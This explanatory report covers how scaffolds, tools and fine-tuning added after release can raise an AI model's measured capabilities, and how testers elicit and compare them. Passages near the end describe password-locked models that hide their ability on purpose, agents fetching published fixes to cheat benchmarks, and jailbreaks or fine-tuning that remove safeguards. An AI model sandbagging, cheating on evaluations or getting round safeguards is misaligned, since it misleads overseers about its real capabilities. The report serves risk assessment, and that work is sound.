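# Accounting for capability gains from scaffolds and tools added after an AI model's risk assessment

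## What a release assessment tests, and what can change afterwards

A release assessment is the set of tests and judgements about an AI model's risks that its developer completes before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published policies that tie such assessments to decisions about their most advanced models. The testers look mainly for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, or doing AI research without supervision. After release, downstream developers (anyone other than the model's developer who builds a system on it) write programs around the model, connect it to search engines and specialist software, and let it run for longer than the testers did. This can increase what the model can do without any change to the model itself, so an assessment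 that was accurate at release can be out of date some months later.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes current practice. Specialists first write out how a harm could come about, then look for the steps that stop most people today. For a novice who wants a biological weapon, laboratory skill may be one such bottleneck. Developers can't test the actual harm, so they use proxy tasks, such as questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, or "capture the flag" exercises, in which an attacker has to find a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable machine. They compare the model's score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A model well below the threshold can be released with ordinary protections, but one that reaches it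 needs stronger safeguards or at least a more demanding test, such as a trial in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the same procedure into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of risk (such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month), constructs a proxy task, draws out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that result to the risk. Later improvements can raise the model's performance above the level measured in the third step, so the extrapolation in the fourth step may start from a result that is too low.

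### The agent loop

A clear prompt can be enough to get a model's best performance on a quiz question. But hacking and research take many steps, and a language model on its own only produces text from text. To turn it into an agent, testers need a scaffold (often called a harness), the program around the model that gives it context, runs its actions and controls when it stops. They also need tools, which are software the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a debugger.

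*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two fit together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the loop would run roughly as follows.

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on file and network access, the current folder and the user's request. Whoever writes the scaffold chooses most of this, including which tools exist at all.
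2. The model produces its output. This is either a final message or a request for a tool call, say a command that lists the files on the target machine.
3. The scaffold carries out the call, or blocks it. Its settings determine what the agent may touch, how long a command may run and what happens when the model's request contains an error.
4. The result goes back into the context. A scan of a machine can print thousands of lines, and the scaffold's author has to choose between passing on all of them, a part or a summary.
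5. The scaffold queries the model again with the longer context. Each model has a context window, a limit on the text that one query can involve, and hundreds of tool calls may exhaust it. Past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. If a shortened history omits a password from an hour ago, the model has to find it again.
6. The loop ends when the model returns a final message instead of another tool call. In a test the scaffold usually also enforces a token budget, the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that an agent may process on one task before it has to stop.

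Codex is close to the simplest possible scaffold design. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes two others. ReAct takes an action, adds the result to the context and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then takes only the best-rated action. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies six separate jobs that a scaffold does. Two of them hardly appear in the list above: keeping plans and files from one step to the next, and checking the work, for instance by running tests and undoing a change that fails them. An agent that checks its work can recover from mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt, with no change to the model.

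### What the score belongs to

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the dependence in a line of notation. At step $t$ the model's action is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c(s_t)),$$

where $s_t$ is the full state of the run, $\pi$ is the model, and $c$ is the scaffold's rule for turning the state into context. The state reaches the model only through $c$. Change $c$ and the actions change, even with $\pi$ held fixed.

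Changing a model's scaffold can have a large effect on its performance. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 45.9% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the standard scaffold, so the 9.5-point gain from changing the scaffold was about twice the gap between the best and worst of them.

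METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over plain ReAct when it ran Opus 4.5 in both scaffolds on its own long software tasks. It compared the model's time horizon in each, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When METR resampled the results to see how much chance could explain, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if neither scaffold had an advantage. This is compatible with the gain of about ten points in the other comparison, because that comparison used different tasks and tested Claude Code against a different scaffold. The ten-point gain is therefore not a general effect of running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

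The scaffold's effect also varies between task sets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they operate websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. Scores can also depend on when the test was run. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, avoids commercial scaffolds partly because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

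A score depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the tasks. A release assessment fixes all five, but after release, downstream developers can change everything except the model.

Testers use that freedom for elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance from a trained model through prompts, scaffolds, tools, computing time or light further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists typical techniques, such as giving the model a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI warns that without elicitation, testers may seriously underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve, and cites research that compares the gains to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

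Elicitation headroom is the difference between the performance measured in the release assessment and what others can later get from the same model. Nobody can observe it on release day. It may be close to zero if the testers were thorough, but it also depends on who uses the model, since a hobbyist and an intelligence service will not get the same performance from it. Some of the changes that increase headroom come from the developer. An AISI list of these includes new tools such as web search, longer context windows and access to fine-tuning (further training on a user's own examples). Other changes come from outside, such as a new agent framework or a new way round the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that do the testing, notes that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools that appear later.

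### Three kinds of gain

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort these improvements by source. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that are independent of advances in the base model.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. One example is Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when run with a technique that generates many lines of reasoning and repeatedly merges them.

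Systems gain comes from what people add to a model after its standard training: tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts, teams of agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a "zero day", a flaw that the software's makers did not know about.

Asset gain comes from giving the model something that the developer and its testers did not have. A government might connect a model to its private list of undisclosed software flaws, or to classified data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues can offer only hypothetical cases, and they admit that the gain is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret.

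These categories overlap. Merging many lines of reasoning requires a program to merge them, so the Qwen result is also partly a systems gain, and a hacking agent typically relies on both better tools and more computing time. The division is still useful because it separates gains by who can obtain them. Inference gain is open to anyone who can pay for the computing. A good scaffold takes skill to design, but others can copy it freely once the design is public. Asset gain is confined to the few organisations that hold the asset. Goemans and colleagues also say that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully push the limits of capability, and that their concern is with the minority that do.

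### When safety rests on inability

Headroom matters most to a developer whose safety case is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. If the developer already treats the model as dangerous and has protected it accordingly, a better scaffold increases the risk somewhat, but if the developer has withheld stronger safeguards because the model scored low, the same scaffold can remove the reason for withholding them. Under a hypothetical policy that required stronger safeguards at 50% on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 would fall below the threshold with the standard scaffold and above it in Claude Code.

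A claim that a model cannot do something needs an upper bound on its abilities, but tests naturally supply lower bounds, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Success on a task proves an ability, while failure proves only that one agent failed in one configuration. Developers know that their safeguards have to cover more than the tests have demonstrated, but they cannot learn from the tests how much more.

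Two recent assessments by METR made reasonable judgements about what a model is unable to do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still judged the model likely unable to automate, fully and reliably, frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. In observations dated September 23 and published in November, METR (2026) was uncertain about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but judged it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

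The margin for error may be small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An inability argument can still hold despite all this if the testers are better at elicitation than the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the attacker, made up of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model. When the wider research community publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it too, and the developer can run the tests again. Retesting is a remedy only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights (the numbers that make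 up a trained model) are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if a second test reveals a danger.

### Two views of the problem

Goemans and colleagues think that relying on assessment before release may become "structurally inefficient". They argue that gains after release are cheap compared with training a new model, that better base models allow more complex scaffolds, and that no developer can anticipate everything others will build. They would keep the tests but add controls on the systems, companies and computing services further along the supply chain.

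The opposing view is that the base model still sets the limit, because no scaffold can draw out an ability the model lacks. On this view, a competent team has done enough if it tests with good tools and keeps a safety margin, which is a gap between the measured score and the capability threshold that allows for headroom and error. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the observation behind this view, that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

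METR found no advantage in Claude Code or Codex, which favours the second view, at least for the two models it tested. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that extends this view, that headroom will shrink as models improve because a better model should need less help from its scaffold. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, the prediction held at best on the easiest questions. On harder ones, the most capable Anthropic model in the comparison gained the most from structured scaffolds.

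## Deciding whose improvements the assessment must cover

Testers can measure what a particular kind of user could get from a model, but not the most the model could ever do, which depends on every program and technique that anyone will ever build around it. The assessor therefore starts by choosing an actor and writing down that actor's skill, money and special assets, the form of access to the model, and a period of time. For example, a test team can try to imitate "a criminal group with a million euros, using the developer's paid interface for six months".

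### The ceiling and the actor

Under a ceiling standard, testers look for the model's best possible performance, whoever might obtain it. AISI leans towards this standard when it calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Under an actor-relative standard, testers look for the best performance that a given actor could obtain. The Frontier Model Forum takes this approach, saying that testers should match their effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given those adversaries' resources and alternatives. Goemans and colleagues see developers moving towards the actor-relative standard, partly because searching for a ceiling requires more and more computing time and scaffold experiments.

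The ceiling standard does not require developers to guess who will attack, so they avoid the risk of testing for amateurs and then facing professionals. But testers cannot show that they have reached the ceiling, and a policy built on it could impose heavy safeguards on a model that only a few organisations could make dangerous. With an actor-relative standard, an outsider can check whether the testers had as much time and money as the actor they named. But the result is only as accurate as the description of that actor, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to describe a weak one.

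In practice the two standards overlap. An early set of elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) targeted the capabilities accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines elicitation as measuring the capabilities that "can likely be attained". Both "plausible" and "likely" are vague unless we know who is trying to attain the capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code addresses this elsewhere by requiring elicitation to match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use.

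Even the strictest standard is defined by what some actor could do. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers should judge a model with public weights by the "upper envelope" of what those weights make possible, which they explain as what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Any ceiling that testers can test will similarly use the strongest plausible actor to represent everyone.

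### Describing the actor

Many companies' safety policies label the expected attacker but give few details. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the policies of twelve developers. Magic, which builds coding models, imagines an attacker who has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and a tester can't tell from that phrase whether to give the model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all.

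Microsoft's policy says that the resources it applies to elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates such policies, scored this commitment at 75% and noted that the policy doesn't say what resources Microsoft assumes attackers have.

Zhang would have developers specify six attributes of a potential attacker: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Past attacks give some idea of which tiers matter. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its sarin programme. Among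 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, one in five involved no more than ten days of planning, and almost all ended within three years. These records are probably a better guide to what attackers can afford than to how long they will need, since AI may speed up preparation.

The assessor can also leave some people out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, generally excludes people with no relevant scientific training, on the grounds that they could not act on the model's advice. It also excludes those who could plan or carry out an attack without the model. This second exclusion makes sense if the policy's test is whether a model newly enables someone. It suits hacking less well, because a team that is already dangerous may gain a great deal from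 finding flaws faster.

Once the actors are defined, testers can use elicitation to represent them. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, and their access to computing power for demanding methods such as teams of agents. The same model can therefore have several relevant scores. Zhang suggests that a test for a basic user might involve only jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), while an expert's test could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and a custom scaffold. Testers can also give the agent hints covering what the actor already knows about the subject. Without these hints, the agent may fail at a step the actor could have completed without its help.

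### When a test team can stand in for an attacker

Redwood Research treats the test as a substitution. The developer replaces the people it doesn't trust with a test team that is at least as capable of doing harm with the model. If the team can't reach a dangerous level of performance, the people it stands in for presumably can't either. (A model that underperforms on purpose is a separate problem, and needs other methods.)

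The argument is simplest for a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. The developer then only has to compare the labour and skill on each side, as with Redwood's 100 contractors and the lone-wolf terrorists. But real deployments change as people invent better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood handles this by treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the test as conditions change.

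A little notation makes the condition clearer. Let $P_a(t)$ be the best performance that actor $a$ can get from the model with the techniques available at time $t$, and let $P_T(t)$ be the best that the test team can get. A test at time $t_0$ bounds the actor if

$$P_T(t_0) \ge P_a(t_0).$$

Suppose the next test comes after an interval $\Delta$, and the actor's performance never falls. Just before that test, the amount by which the actor can exceed the last measured result is

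$$P_a(t_0+\Delta) - P_T(t_0),$$

or nothing, if this is negative. The developer can reduce the excess by testing more often or by employing a team much better than the actor. It can also allow for the excess in advance. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques, giving the result a limited period of validity, or both.

It isn't obvious how a developer would know that its team is good enough. METR proposed in its 2024 guidelines that evaluators state that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their result. Ideally, another team would then try. The claim can at least be tested this way, although METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

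Comparing the headcounts of red teams and attackers can mislead, because a red team may have to divide its weeks among several risks and model versions, while an attacker can spend months on one target. Assessors should compare the hours each side spends on the same task.

Techniques that an actor develops and keeps private are a harder problem, because a test team can't learn about them from published research. Goemans and colleagues give the example of the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

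No team can use a technique that nobody has invented yet. Redwood accepts that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. Repeating the test will catch a new technique once it is public, but only after attackers have had the chance to use it. Retesting therefore shortens the time during which the developer's assessment is wrong, but only for as long as the developer controls the model.

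### Interface, open weights and theft

How much control the developer keeps depends on the form of access.

| | Developer's interface | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can change | Prompts, scaffold, tools and computing time; fine-tuning if the developer offers it | All of these, and the weights themselves | The same as with open weights |
| Who can do it | Account holders | Anyone with the skill and hardware; others can download the results | The thief, and anyone who receives a copy |
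| What the developer can see | Use of its own service | Very little | Very little, possibly not even the theft |
| Whether the developer can undo it | Yes, by patching, restricting or withdrawing the model | No | Not for the stolen copies |

An interface limits the changes users can make, but METR warned that even without fine-tuning it is hard to set an upper bound on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Tse and colleagues say that developers can assess a hosted model as they intend to run it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but the Frontier Model Forum describes a more cautious practice. Developers test a version with fewer refusals, because even attackers with few resources can get round the usual ones. This practice seems right for measuring capability, and Tse and colleagues themselves note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through a fine-tuning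 service.

With open weights, the assessor can no longer treat the actors separately. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and acknowledge that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But once a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

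OpenAI ran a ceiling test before it released the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises. The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capability. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

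Few attackers can fine-tune a model as well as the company that made it, so this is good evidence about what fine-tuning could achieve in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later scaffolds and tools. The comparison with o3 doesn't remove that weakness, because OpenAI could have restricted o3 if a new tool had made it dangerous, and it had no such option with gpt-oss.

A staged release gives a developer more time to change course, because it can see what outsiders manage to do with the model while access is still only through an interface. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first. The developer then offered access through an interface, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

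An actor who steals a hosted model's weights has the same access as if the model were open, so the assessor also has to consider which actors could steal them. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain the most help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. That is a reasonable ground for testing a novice without access to the weights, but it doesn't apply to a capable state.

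### One model, three actors

Suppose a developer plans to offer a model through a paid interface, without fine-tuning, and wants to know how much it could help with hacking. The table gives one reasonable set of test conditions.

| Actor | Skill and access | Tools to grant | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public agent product | General technical literacy, no hacking experience; one ordinary account | The product as sold, including any web search and command line; published jailbreaks | Up to $1,000 | One month |
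| Funded criminal group | Ten experienced professionals; many accounts | Custom scaffolds, teams of agents, debuggers, commercial attack tools and rented servers; a model with few refusals | Up to €1 million for the whole operation | Six months |
| State with private data | A large specialist organisation; stolen weights | All of the above, plus fine-tuning, a private practice network and a stock of undisclosed software flaws | Over $10 million | More than six months, with repeated tests |

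The novice resembles the attacker in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. That attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise, can query a commercial model repeatedly, and has no laboratory. The budget is Zhang's lowest tier.

The criminal group comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which defines a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. Zhang describes a much weaker group of five people with $50,000 to $1 million and at most a week. If "several months" means six, the first group can put in about fifty times as much labour as the second. It is sensible to test the stronger group first because if it can't make the model dangerous, the weaker one almost certainly can't. If the weaker group were tested first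 and failed, the stronger one might still succeed.

Few developers will delay a release for six months to run this test. Thirty testers could do the same 60 person-months of work in two months, but they would not have the techniques that other people will publish over the following four months. The developer therefore still needs a safety margin or another test.

The state is the hardest to imitate, because the developer doesn't have its data. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities on evaluations that include restricted assets, though they warn that the results may not generalise from one set of assets to another. As a rough substitute, the developer could give the agent some unpublished flaws and measure how much further it gets. This would show whether such data matters, but not how much a particular state could gain. Anthropic had trouble even with a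 lesser case. In February 2026, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. For a state, the developer may have to record that its test sets no upper bound, and then rely on safeguards and on keeping the weights secure.

If the developer later published the weights, the novice's row would change the most. Its budget could stay at $1,000, but its tools would have to include any fine-tuned copy or custom scaffold that a more capable group might put online.

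## Designing a test that isolates the effect of a scaffold

Once an assessor has chosen an actor, the next step is to measure how much that actor's scaffold and tools add to the model's performance. The basic experiment is to run the same model in two scaffolds on the same tasks and subtract one score from the other. But the scores can also differ by chance, or because the provider changed the model, one agent found the answers online, or one scaffold never worked properly with the test. Most of the effort in a good experiment goes into ruling out these other explanations.

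### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Let $S(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$. Suppose a developer tests model $m_0$ in scaffold $h_0$ and then releases it, although another scaffold, $g_0$, is also available at the time of the test. A year later, a new scaffold $h_1$ and a new model $m_1$ come out.

| Comparison | Scores to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
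| Two scaffolds at one date | $S(m_0,g_0)$ and $S(m_0,h_0)$ | How much the choice of scaffold mattered at release |
| The same model, tested again later | $S(m_0,h_1)$ and $S(m_0,h_0)$ | Headroom that opened after release |
| A new model in an old scaffold | $S(m_1,h_0)$ and either $S(m_0,h_0)$ or $S(m_1,h_1)$ | How far the model has improved, or how much it relies on the new scaffold |

Grok 4 is an example of the first comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, it scored 58.6% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 72–75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. A gap like this can show that a release assessment used a poor scaffold, but not that anything changed after release, since a better test team could have found the same gain at the time.

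Only a later test of the same model measures headroom that opened after its release. Even then, $h_0$ has to be the best scaffold available at the model's release, or the difference will include what the testers originally missed by using a weaker one. In the closest published example, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) hosted their own copy of an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and ran it in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold designed for Qwen models. In each release, the model attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The success rate did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. This suggests that months of work on a scaffold can add little, but the study covers only one product, and a ten-minute limit on each task may have held back the later releases. Strictly, only releases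 that came out after the model count as later scaffolds.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested a new model in an old scaffold by running Claude Opus 5 in a September 2025 release of Claude Code, a year older than the one they otherwise used with it. Opus 5 solved 34 of 45 hard tasks in the old release and 35 or 36 in the newer one, which cost more than twice as much to run. It therefore gained almost nothing on these tasks from a year of changes to Claude Code. An older model might have gained a lot, because it may need help with steps that Opus 5 can manage alone.

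To find out, a tester would have to run both models in both scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach, called a factorial design, because it shows whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Using one scaffold for every model is simpler and ranks the models fairly within that scaffold, but it can't measure what another scaffold would add.

### The procedure

AISI's teams follow its elicitation protocol so that their results are reproducible and comparable. Under the protocol, researchers establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. The protocol also covers data leakage, fixing egregious failures and using tools properly. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that will change with experience. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,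 Evaluation and Science, gives more detail. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide deals mainly with tests simpler than agent runs, but many of the practices also apply to agents.

A test of a scaffold would go roughly as follows.

1. Fix the model version, and record the provider and settings. The model's name isn't enough. After DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model, the same name in its interface led to V4.1-Flash. In the scaffold OpenCode, Liu and Han got 19 of 45 tasks from the old model and 27 from the new one. Anyone who re-tested "the same model" in a new scaffold could have credited the scaffold with that difference. The scaffold's version matters as well, since Codex went through 518 releases in 293 days.

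2. Hold some tasks back. The International Network suggests three sets that don't overlap: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts and scaffold, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the last set during tuning. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested a scaffold that an automatic method had improved using the very tasks in the final test. It gained 3 to 7 points, and they warn readers not to treat this as a fair comparison.

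3. Set a competent baseline. The old scaffold needs working tools and prompts that suit the model, because otherwise the experiment will count simple repairs as headroom. A pilot run helps here. If the score is far below what the developer or others have published, there is probably a fault in the set-up.

4. Vary one component at a time. With one Qwen model, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than two other scaffolds, and the transcripts showed that a length limit was cutting off the model's responses. Liu and Han raised only that limit and reran the 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.076). Changing one component in one scaffold can still mislead. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that another Qwen model writes before it answers, its score fell by 11 points in a minimal scaffold and changed little in two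 others.

5. Equalise the token budgets, or at least record what each scaffold used. Three scaffolds that all scored about 83% without a common budget scored 54%, 49% and 34% when Liu and Han counted every attempt above about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. An equal budget favours the scaffold that uses fewer tokens, so testers should report the scores with and without it. (Scores across a range of budgets are more informative still.)

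6. Repeat the runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero didn't remove the variation.

7. Read the transcripts of failed attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI article, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't tell anyone whether more engineering would have solved more tasks. If the scaffold cut off the instructions or a tool crashed, the testers should repair the fault and rerun the task. They should look equally hard for such faults in both scaffolds, or the one that got more attention will appear better.

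8. Check the successes for cheating. When Liu and Han first gave their agents web access, 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug. Of the scored attempts that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Zheng and colleagues found fixes left inside the test environments themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points when they removed them. A new scaffold with a search tool could therefore show a large gain merely because it gives the agent access to the answers.

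9. Report negative results. AISI asks its researchers to do this partly to avoid duplicated work. It also prevents a bias: at the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty useless scaffolds will appear to make a difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison made, including those the user might prefer not to report.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

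Most earlier studies compared scaffolds using one run of each, so they couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. As a control, Liu and Han reran the same model, scaffold and tasks with nothing changed. They tested whether switching scaffolds changed the results more than rerunning did.

The experiment covered seven models and three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products that provide file-editing tools and long instructions and automatically shorten the history, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, each of which would take a person more than an hour, and four models also attempted a larger set of 447. The agents had no internet access. The table gives the number of hard tasks solved, with repeated runs separated by commas.

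| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14* | 17, 18 | 19*, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

*Technical faults reduced the OpenCode run to 44 tasks and the Claude Code run to 43.

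No scaffold was best overall. Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds were within 1.5 points of each other, and chance could explain all of the differences. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. In the median case, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as a rerun. Switching models changed 26%. Results were similar for one model on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks.

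Some pairs of scaffold and model were exceptions. OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by less than 2 points on the larger set. Cost also depended on the pair. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

The two runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show why reruns are useful. In the first run, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference that a team doing only that run would have reported as a scaffold effect. Over both runs together, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

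This is good evidence that capable general-purpose coding scaffolds are now close to interchangeable for many models, and it is consistent with METR's result, which did not find an advantage for Claude Code. But it compares scaffolds that existed at the same time, so it doesn't measure gains that became possible after a model's release. It also doesn't put an upper bound on what a scaffold built for one purpose, such as hacking, could add.

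### When a low score doesn't mean low ability

Liu and Han also cite a much larger difference. In the *Claw-SWE-Bench* study, the OpenClaw scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full one, using the same model, GLM 5.1. The current version of the study, which averages three runs, gives 19.3% and 71.2%.

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable, and the benchmark couldn't apply the patch for 69.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply. On the tasks where the minimal adapter's patch didn't fail this way, the model solved about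 62%, so most of the 52-point gap was due to the format of the answer.

An assessor who saw only the 19% result could have concluded that the model was poor at repairing software. If someone later fixed the connection, the model would appear to have gained 52 points, although its ability to repair software had not changed. A downstream developer might make that fix in an afternoon, so testers should look for such faults before claiming that a model cannot do something.

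A model can also score low because it withholds effort. *The Elicitation Game* studied models built to show their real ability only when the prompt contains a password. Many elicitation methods recovered the hidden ability from these models on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. These models may be an easy case, since the researchers also built others to resist elicitation more strongly.

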